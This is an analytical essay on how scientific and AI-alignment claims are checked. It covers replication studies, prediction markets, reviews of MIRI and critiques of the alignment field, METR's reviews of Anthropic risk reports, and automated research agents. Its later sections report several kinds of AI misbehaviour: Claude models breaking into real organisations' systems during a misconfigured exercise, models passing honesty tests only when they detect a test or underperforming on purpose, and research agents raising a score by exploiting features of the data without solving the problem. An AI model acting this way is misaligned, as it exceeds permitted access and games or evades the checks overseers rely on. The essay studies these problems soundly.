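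The hoaxers had no controls to support their conclusion that these fields were corrupt. They would have had to send equally bad papers to psychology journals to show that gender studies has lower standards than psychology, and some sincere papers to the original journals to show that referees could not tell good work from bad. They also revised their papers on referees' advice and sent rejected ones elsewhere, so seven acceptances out of 20 papers is not a rate of false acceptance. Mikko Lagerspetz, a sociologist who reconstructed the project in 2021, found that more influential journals were more likely to reject the papers and that papers claiming to have data did better.

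Referees in most fields take data on trust. The psychologist Diederik Stapel published dozens of papers based on invented data, some of them in leading journals. The Bogdanov affair in physics showed that nonsense can be accepted outside politicised fields too. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fake paper about a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals. The paper had flaws that a competent referee should have seen, but at least 157 journals accepted it, while 98 rejected it. The results show that false acceptance was common among these journals, but not whether it was more common than at subscription journals, which Bohannon did not test.

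### Replication projects

Psychologists tested their literature more systematically. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Ninety-seven of the originals had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one that would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. In 2015 the group reported that only 36% of these effects were significant in the repeat studies, and that effects were on average about half as large as in the originals. The 39% success rate given by Zimmer (2026) in *The New York Times* is the share of replications that the replicating teams themselves judged successful.

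The newest large project had similar results across more subjects. It was part of SCORE, a programme with 865 researchers and funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated by the usual standard of a significant effect in the original direction. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Small samples in the replications can't explain most of the failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

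Replication rates ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across six disciplines, including economics, psychology and sociology, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Rates can also be low outside social science. Zimmer reports that cancer biologists who repeated 50 experiments confirmed fewer than half of the results.

Replication still requires judgment. If a 2009 study of American voters used President Obama as an example, a team repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama or the current president. The choice depends on which features of the original study matter to the theory. Researchers must also decide what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got replication success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which counts the original data as evidence for the original result.

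Experts can reach different answers from the same data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), other SCORE researchers gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. Only 34% of the reanalyses produced nearly the same result as the original, although 74% led to the same conclusion.

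Every paper in these projects had passed peer review, so referees had let through many findings that did not hold up. But replicators tested only published papers, and no one knows how many worse ones the referees rejected. As the earlier calculation shows, fairly accurate referees can produce a literature that is half good if most of the papers they receive are bad. The replicators also chose only positive results, some of which had probably benefited from luck, so some decline on retesting was inevitable.

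### Betting on which studies would fail

Anna Dreber and colleagues wanted to know whether psychologists could predict which studies would fail to replicate. While the Open Science Collaboration was replicating studies, Dreber's team set up prediction markets in which researchers traded contracts on individual studies. A contract paid out only if the study replicated. If it paid one dollar and traded at 30 cents, traders collectively thought the study had about a 30% chance of replicating. The traders also gave their own estimates in a survey before trading.

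Dreber and colleagues published the results in 2015. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) includes 40 of these studies. The market was right about 70% of them and the survey about 58%. Only 37.5% of the 40 studies replicated, so anyone who predicted failure every time would have been right 62.5% of the time. The market beat that by just three studies, and the survey did worse. But nobody knew beforehand that the replication rate would be so low.

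The next well-known test was more convincing. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and found no significant evidence for eight of the original findings. Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) describes the people who bet on the results as very accurate. Their market was right about 18 of the 21 experiments, whereas predicting that every finding would replicate would have been right about 13.

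Across four such projects, markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 66%, according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*. Discussion can work as well as betting. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people who discussed studies in groups correctly predicted the outcomes of 84% of 25 replications. SCORE used both methods to forecast results for 3,000 papers. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues checked the forecasts against 37 replications. The market was right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. Zimmer reports a later check against 132 replications, in which experts were right about three-quarters of the time.

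Forecasters tend to overestimate how many findings will replicate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), traders expected 70% of a set of classic psychology findings to replicate, but only 57% did. In the earlier markets the average overestimate was 14 percentage points.

The traders' mistakes also seem to overlap. If 51 people judged independently and each was right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. Real markets with roughly that many traders have been right much less often, probably because traders read the same papers and rely on the same clues.

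Success at forecasting replications may not carry over to forecasting tests of new ideas. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, researchers bet on whether new experiments would support 22 hypotheses, and neither the market nor a survey predicted the results well. Someone judging a published study can look for a small sample, a result that only just reached significance or an effect that seems too large. Before an experiment there are no results to inspect, so forecasters must rely more on their understanding of the subject.

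### Judgment that the gates do not use

The forecasters' limited success suggests that researchers in a field can make useful judgments that its gatekeepers do not act on. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* gives an idea of what gatekeepers might gain by using them. Researchers bet on whether 41 experiments from a leading journal would replicate, knowing that the studies with the highest and lowest prices would be repeated. Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated, compared with only four of the 12 with the lowest. If the journal had published only the top 12 of these 24 papers, the share that replicated would have been 83% instead of 58%, but it would also have turned away four papers that replicated.

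Referees may fail to use this judgment because editors ask them whether a paper is new, important and properly done, and a referee can recommend a paper on those grounds while privately doubting that the effect is real. Forecasters have to judge only whether the effect is real, and dozens of them contribute to the answer instead of three referees. Payment for accuracy seems to matter less, since unpaid surveys were only slightly less accurate than markets in the pooled results.

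Forecasters also had an advantage over the original referees, because by the time they placed their bets, psychologists were openly discussing why findings failed to replicate, and many had learned to distrust small samples. A fairer test would be to ask referees, when a paper arrives, for the probability that its findings will replicate, then repeat a random selection of accepted and rejected studies. Until someone does this, it is hard to say how much of the forecasters' knowledge was available when the papers were under review.

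Journals sometimes refuse to publish corrections. Zimmer describes how the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell repeated a published AI study, failed to get the original results and had her paper rejected for lack of novelty. The NIH plans to start a journal for replications. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of its institutes, doubts that more places to publish will be enough, because universities may still give replications little weight in hiring and promotion.

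### Registered reports and other reforms

For a registered report, referees review the question and methods before anyone collects data, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result. Referees therefore can't favour a paper because its finding is exciting, and authors have less reason to search their data for an exciting result.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Psychologists' hypotheses are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so the format probably lets through many negative results that would otherwise go unpublished. But researchers may also choose it for riskier hypotheses, or to retest findings they already doubt.

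Courtney Soderberg and colleagues, also in 2021, asked 353 researchers to rate registered reports and comparable ordinary papers. The raters thought the registered reports were more rigorous and about as creative. This is encouraging, but it relies on the kind of expert opinion that the reform was meant to improve, and careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of heart disease treatments and supplements, all funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance. Registration probably stopped some researchers from choosing a favourable outcome after seeing the results, though better routine care may also have made it harder for new treatments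 to show a benefit.

These studies show that reforms change what journals publish, but they do not measure whether more of the findings replicate. In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a 2023 paper that had seemed to supply that evidence. In it, four laboratories that used large samples and other recommended practices reported that 86% of their attempts to replicate their own new findings had succeeded. The journal retracted the paper partly because the researchers had wrongly stated that they had registered the relevant analyses in advance.

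SCORE cannot show whether the reforms work, because its papers appeared between 2009 and 2018, when many of the reforms were new or had not begun. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication rates over those years. The case for sharing data and code is stronger. The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE researchers could obtain the data for only 24% of 600 papers. When authors had shared both data and code, the researchers at least approximately reproduced the published result for 91% of the papers they retested, compared with 38% when they had to rebuild the data from public sources. Careful authors may be more willing to share, so sharing may not have caused the whole difference. But it lets other people check an analysis whether or not its author was careful.

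## Alignment research: what can be checked and who judges the rest

Replication projects in psychology worked because a second team could recruit new subjects and run a study again. Alignment researchers can often repeat an experiment more easily, because a copy of a model behaves much like the original. But their most important claims concern systems nobody has built yet, or situations nobody would create on purpose.

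### Four kinds of claim

Some alignment research consists of theorems. In one example, two programs that can read each other's code must each decide whether to cooperate. Both follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other program will". Each program's choice depends on the other's, yet both cooperate. The proof uses Martin Löb's 1955 theorem that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate.

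Anyone who knows some logic can check this argument. Whether it helps make AI safe is a separate question, since current AI systems are not short programs that prove theorems about one another. Even a researcher the original paper credits with the main result wrote in 2026 that such work has little connection to aligning the AIs now being developed.

A benchmark result is a score on a fixed set of tasks, such as the share of questions a model answers truthfully, and other researchers can confirm it by running the same tasks. Experiments on current models can also be repeated. Researchers might train a model to pursue a hidden goal and ask a second team to identify it. If the second team succeeds, a third can try too. But someone still has to judge whether the same methods would find a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training, when nobody knows what to look for or whether there is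 anything to find.

The fourth kind of claim is about how future, more capable systems will behave. Developers cannot safely test this by giving a system a real chance to do serious harm. If they simulate that chance instead, the system may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Testing a weaker model is safer, but a model too weak to deceive its testers provides little evidence about one that could.

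Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them.

### A perfect score on an honesty test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model will admit its mistakes when it manages a company's accounts. To test this directly, the developer would have to let the model manage real accounts and wait for a serious lie. Researchers instead write 1,000 exercises that tempt the model to lie. In one, the model has made an error in a spreadsheet and the user asks whether everything is in order. The researchers first confirm that the model can recognise the error, so that a false answer would show dishonesty rather than ignorance. The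 model answers honestly all 1,000 times.

A model that lied at random in one out of 10,000 such situations would still have a 90% chance of answering all 1,000 exercises honestly. At 95% confidence, 1,000 honest answers are compatible with a rate of up to about three lies per 1,000. If the model faced a million similar situations a day, it could tell about 3,000 lies daily at that rate. The researchers could lower this limit by writing more exercises, but only if the exercises resemble the situations the model will face at work.

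Honesty tests may look different to a model from the real situations they are meant to represent. A model that gets a perfect score might be honest in general, but it might also have learned from similar exercises in training, or be honest only when it suspects a test. Suppose the developer thinks general honesty and honesty only in tests are equally likely. Suppose also that a generally honest model would get a perfect score 95% of the time, and a model that is honest only in tests, but usually recognises them, would get one 90% of the time. A perfect score then raises the probability of general honesty from 50% to just 51%. If the only alternative were a model that lies carelessly and has a 5% chance of a perfect score, the same result would raise the probability to 95%.

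The researchers can try to disguise the test. If this cut the second model's chance of a perfect score to 45%, a perfect score would raise the probability of general honesty to 68%. But somebody has to estimate how well the disguise works, and a model may detect the test without showing it. Researchers can look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning or internal activity, but these signs are also proxies whose reliability someone has to judge.

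*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an accident that showed Anthropic how its Claude models behaved outside a test. The models were supposed to attack simulated computer systems and had been told they had no internet access. A mistake in the setup had connected them to the open internet, and in four cases they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A wider search covered about 481 million, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found all four incidents and no others as serious.

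Even a company with every transcript can find it difficult to decide what its models' behaviour means. If a model believed it was in a simulation, breaking in was part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it called this misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment. But the company had told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a description it later withdrew, according to a critic whose list of complaints appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

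### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Funders had to judge alignment research long before models could carry out such break-ins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago, was one of the first organisations in the field. By 2016 it was mainly working on agent foundations, a search for mathematical theories of how an ideal reasoner would behave, including when it reasons about itself. The theorem about cooperating programs belongs to this line of research.

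Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it arranged reviews of five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered its best. The twelve anonymous reviewers were four of the funder's technical advisers and eight outside experts, according to MIRI's reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

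The funder published some of the reports in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One outsider and two advisers reviewed the first paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on how a formal logical system can reason about itself. The paper had already appeared in the proceedings of a conference on computer-assisted proof, so referees had accepted it as a contribution to logic. The funder also needed to know whether it would help make AI safer, which those referees had no reason to consider.

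According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the advisers thought agent foundations had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research. They agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was also unimpressed by the amount of progress, comparing all the work under review to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

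A MIRI employee later objected that the funder had left out the one paper MIRI had written mainly for academics. Outsiders who read the exchange also noticed that it was unclear whether MIRI was building a useful theory and explaining it badly, or whether the theory wasn't useful. A reviewer who can't see the point of a paper will report much the same thing in either case. The more sceptical readers thought that people who couldn't explain the value of their work had probably not produced much of value.

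Open Philanthropy nevertheless granted MIRI $500,000, in effect judging the organisation separately from its papers. It gave weight to MIRI's early work describing the alignment problem, MIRI's potential to improve and the chance to increase the supply of research. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest to date and said there was a strong chance of renewal.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. The main new evidence was a very favourable review, by a machine-learning researcher whom the funder considered outstanding, of a single result called logical induction. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, such as a claim about the trillionth digit of pi, before anyone has proved or refuted them. Most of the funder's advisers remained sceptical.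 Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a larger grant to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

One expert's enthusiasm is weak evidence if a funder has consulted many experts. If each of 12 qualified readers had a 10% chance of greatly admiring an unimportant result, at least one would do so 72% of the time. But the funder was betting that MIRI's unusual approach might be extremely valuable. For that kind of bet, a result that one excellent researcher loves and others dismiss may be a better choice than one that everybody finds acceptable.

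Later events support part of the advisers' judgment. Deep learning has produced today's most capable AI systems, and agent foundations has had little to do with how companies train or test them. This doesn't show that the research the advisers preferred will solve the problem. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years. A committee made the decision, and its view of the arguments for and against had changed little.

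### Review on a forum

Many alignment researchers post their work on LessWrong, an online forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where readers comment and vote on it. They can get detailed criticism within a day. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, compared with three years in other fields.

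To join the Alignment Forum, an author must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. This requirement keeps out people who know nothing about the subject. It also means members choose people whose work they already like, as members of an academic school of thought do.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has criticised the forum LessWrong from a sympathetic position. He warned that unsupported claims endorsed on LessWrong, such as that AIs will be rational agents, led some established academics to see its users as confident beginners. In 2023 Krueger also listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. Some did not know how to write such papers and others were too busy. Another answer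 was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." In Polanyi's account, a field keeps its standards because neighbouring specialists read its work, and these researchers had stopped trying to reach them.

Forum review has an advantage over review at most journals because objections appear beside the work for everyone to read. LessWrong also asks members to reassess old posts. When they reassessed an essay by John Wentworth about what had gone wrong with alignment research, one reader gave it minus four points and another plus four.

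### Wentworth's charge

Wentworth's December 2024 essay compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them in the park. Wentworth argues that these researchers choose problems they can make progress on over those that decide whether humanity survives.

In one of Wentworth's imaginary cases, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people rely on is misleading. She correctly concludes that she has made no progress and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. He produces some small results, feels encouraged, and gets another grant. Wentworth thinks Bob has contributed nothing to the central problem, but funders can see Bob's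 results and can't easily tell whether they matter.

Selection of this kind can change a field even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, 20% of the first group and 80% of the second have results to show, and funders renew only those people. After two years, four are still working on the hard problem and 64 on the easy one. As Wentworth says, this would happen even if the easy problem were the right one to work on, so the mechanism is not evidence that the field has chosen badly. In his essay, he assumes that it has and leaves the arguments for this to other posts.

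He adds that newcomers tend to flinch from a hard problem when they can't see how to begin, and then find reasons to work on something else. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see where to start, and keeping them mostly apart from the existing field. One reader asked whether anyone had given physics postdocs the central problems to see if they made progress. That would be a fair test of his proposal, though someone would have to judge the progress.

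Some replies disputed specific claims. Wentworth blamed much of the trouble on student clubs that recruited ordinary undergraduates. A commenter replied that only about 20% of recent participants in MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, had been undergraduates. Another commenter thought Wentworth was far too sure that Bob was wasting his time, arguing that theoretical objections to debate do not rule out an imperfect version that works well enough.

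A more general reply was that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might now be in the position GPT-2 was in when OpenAI released it. That early language model could write a plausible news story about unicorns, but many academics were uninterested, and nobody knew whether it was an amusement or, as it turned out, a step towards general intelligence. Wentworth partly agreed, and said interpretability could plausibly reach the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. The example makes it harder to dismiss work for looking superficial. It also supports Wentworth's view that popularity is a poor guide to importance, since the GPT-2 paper was unpopular.

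Another commenter pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are hard. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, once published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. If most of these theorists are wrong, some of them have probably spent years on an irrelevant problem, which wastes as much effort as working on an easy one.

The sharpest critic said that agent foundations was the ungrounded work, a castle in the clouds, and that alignment research became grounded only when people began to experiment on real models. A defender of the theorists asked what grounded predictions the experimenters could make about superintelligent systems, and found the answers either uncontroversial or irrelevant to whether such a system would seize resources or resist control. Both sides wanted research grounded in reality, but neither could name an observation available today that would settle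 the dispute.

One reader proposed that funders could avoid judging the research themselves by asking forecasters how much MIRI would like a piece of work in five years. The forecasters could be scored, but the scores would measure how well they predicted MIRI's taste, so the method would help only people who already trusted MIRI.

### Ngo's retrospective and Dai's reply

Richard Ngo, who has worked in machine learning and AI governance and now works on agent foundations, put more of the blame on the funders. In a 2026 retrospective, he argued that Open Philanthropy had mistaken prestige for good judgment. Holden Karnofsky, who led its work on AI, first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and gave great weight to their lack of endorsements from impressive experts. After well-known people praised Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, Karnofsky took the risk seriously but gave most of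 the money to prestigious institutions. By Ngo's count, the funder's AI safety grants in 2017 included $30 million to OpenAI and almost $10 million to university groups, compared with $3.75 million to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy had partly justified MIRI's share by noting that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers. Ngo objected that most of those researchers did not yet take the problem seriously, so their lack of interest was weak evidence about the solution. Open Philanthropy also disclosed a conflict of interest. Two of its technical advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

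Ngo acknowledges that he has a stake too, and adds that agent foundations seemed unpromising to him for his first five years in the field. His best evidence is that MIRI recognised the importance of advanced AI years before most academics. Such a track record is the kind of evidence Goldman thinks novices should value most. But it shows that MIRI was early to notice a problem, and a funder wanted to know who was likely to solve it.

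Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates, replied that Ngo had paid too little attention to how bad people in general, and MIRI in particular, are at strategy and philosophy. For years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team that might include a single philosopher. Dai wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that plan.

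Ngo asked for evidence that the plan was still active in 2016. Dai cited a statement from around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction, and a later conversation with someone who had worked at MIRI. He accepted that by 2016 the organisation was moving towards a more limited kind of AI. Ngo also argued that the plan would have failed safely, because its first step was to understand agency, and a team that never did so would not have built anything. Dai doubted that solving agent foundations would have been enough to make the later steps safe.

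The exchange weakens the case for giving the money to whoever was right early. MIRI may have had better judgment than its critics about the importance of AI but worse judgment about what to do. Kahneman and Klein found that auditors' judgment was uneven in the same way, which they could measure because auditors' mistakes eventually come to light. Ngo reports that a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic suggested following the field's progress by using Claude and seeing how aligned it was. That would check how Claude treats its users, but the honesty test showed that good behaviour in ordinary conditions may reveal little about behaviour when the stakes are high.

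### Insularity and academia's weaknesses

Researchers who review one another's work on their own forum and depend heavily on one funder can easily come to share a mistake. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The publication Transformer, which also gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that researchers, funders and company staff in London and the San Francisco Bay Area are often one another's friends, colleagues or partners.

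Some evidence suggests that this isolation harms the research. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing methods they could have read about. Outsiders can check this complaint by comparing the papers. Another group of researchers has criticised studies of scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals, by comparing them to 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. Investigators in the ape studies hoped for a positive result and read too much into the animals' behaviour. Most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that powerful AI was near.

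But academia is a flawed standard for judging the field. Until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", in Krueger's words, so they spent years ignoring a problem that many of them now study. University researchers often lack the computing power and model access that the work requires. Their reviewers are overworked, and some have had ChatGPT do their reviews, which a leading machine-learning conference has condemned. Academics also tend to choose problems that are easy to study. Ngo points out that theorists of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, long concentrated on unrealistically simple cases because it was easier to prove things about them.

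Companies have the models and the money, but they also decide what their researchers may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This bias is different from insularity, and a wider readership would not remove it, because readers never see the papers that go unpublished or unwritten.

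Academic reviewers are probably most useful where alignment experts share a hope or fear that could affect how they read an experiment. A psychologist who knows nothing about neural networks may still ask what the control group was, and a statistician can see that 1,000 exercises are too few. Neither is likely to know whether a result on this year's model will hold for next year's. Alignment experts know more about that, but their track record is hard to check. The field now has its own journal, *Alignment*, but companies have turned to a different kind of outside judge for the riskiest decisions.

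### METR's review of a risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its own models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in the previous edition to "low". Nobody could safely test this rating directly.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the rating with a chain of claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic gives four grounds for the second claim, including its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models in deliberately adverse ways, and its tests of the new models. The report also argues that monitoring and other safeguards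 would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

That limitation could affect several of the grounds at once. If a misaligned model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, it could pass every check for the same reason, just as specialists who learned the same faulty statistics can all miss the same flaw.

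METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to be aligned. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

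An outside judge had therefore accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. If the models were safe because they were well aligned, a more capable model with the same training might be safe too, but if they were safe because they could not cause a catastrophe, that reassurance ends when a new model can. METR's explanation, that the models lacked the ability, is easier to check because people can watch a model fail at difficult tasks, although a model might also fail on purpose.

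Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. Readers still have to rely on METR's account of the unpublished examples.

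An earlier review, in March, rested on different grounds. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found weaknesses in the supporting argument. METR was confident partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such use can reveal harms that would show up within weeks, but not a model that is waiting for a better opportunity to sabotage.

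METR had much more access for its next two reviews, published on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. In the other review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

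Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists could check their work. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly reviewer and nobody would know. METR also has close ties to the people it judges. Transformer notes that its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that it has hired from organisations in the same circle of funders. This background helps METR's staff understand what they are evaluating. Their criticisms of Anthropic suggest they are willing to displease it, but they could still share its assumptions about where the danger lies.

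### Comparison with mathematics, physics and philosophy

Alignment researchers can check their theorems as mathematicians do, and a program such as Lean can confirm every step. They have more trouble with definitions. When mathematicians write a famous conjecture in Lean, they already agree on what it means and can compare the formal statement with the original. A theorem about honest AI needs a definition of honesty that applies to a network of billions of numbers, and researchers have no agreed original to compare it with. Mathematicians can also leave a question open. The dispute over the abc conjecture has lasted 14 years without endangering anyone, but a company has to decide whether a model is safe enough before releasing it.

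Theoretical physics is a closer comparison, because string theorists also reason about conditions they cannot reach. Dawid's arguments have counterparts in alignment, as when Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models to support a claim about new ones. Unlike strings, however, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Alignment researchers do have the advantage of getting more capable models to study every few months, so they can test whether last year's predictions held at this year's level of ability. String theorists have no prospect of approaching the scale of strings in such small steps. But even after a series of successes, alignment researchers' predictions may fail at the first model able to deceive them.

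The dispute between Wentworth and his critics most resembles the one in philosophy between the analytic philosophers and the pluralists of 1979. Each side thinks the other works on the wrong questions, and each trains and praises people who agree with it. Alignment researchers, however, make more claims that events can test. Open Philanthropy's advisers tied their judgment of agent foundations to whether deep learning would lead to transformative AI, and it is hard to think of a comparable bet between a phenomenologist and a logician. Mistakes in alignment can also do more harm to the side that loses the argument. A philosopher whom Princeton would not hire could teach phenomenology somewhere else, and Princeton's mistake, if it was one, did little harm to that philosopher's students. If a developer trusts the wrong school of alignment research and releases a dangerous system, the researchers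 who objected are exposed to the danger too.

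## Automated research: more output and shared errors

A company deciding whether a new model is safe can now ask AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, to do some of the research. Research agents search the literature, write code, run experiments and draft papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed such systems up to June 2026. One of them, The AI Scientist, wrote complete papers for about $15 each. Another, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. A third ran more than 20 experiments overnight and removed claims that its results did not support.

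Kong and colleagues found that AI produces plausible work faster than it can verify it. Its code may run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm, and its ideas often look weaker once tested. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), another survey, finds that agents are good at searching, coding and drafting, but much worse at validating results and abandoning weak ideas. It considers them most credible in fields such as computer science, where a computer can quickly run and check the output. Agents can do much of alignment research because it consists of running code, but people still have to judge what the results imply about a model's behaviour.

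### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving agents an alignment problem whose solutions could be scored. The problem, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, was how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the experiment simulated this with two small language models. The weaker model judged which of two chat replies was better, making many mistakes, and the stronger model had to learn from those judgments.

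The score was the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time with that training. A method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

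Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000. They shared findings on a forum and could submit as many attempts as they liked to a program that kept the correct answers hidden. Some of the agents' successes came from approaches the researchers had expected to fail.

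The methods did not always work on other tasks and models. Wen and colleagues tested two of them on mathematics and coding problems, and one failed on coding. They then took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly, but add that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they started with.

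The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On the coding problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a better way to train a small model.

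Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each training method covered. A model that improves from 60% to 80% on a benchmark has covered half the distance. They took the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, even if it reached a perfect score on another.

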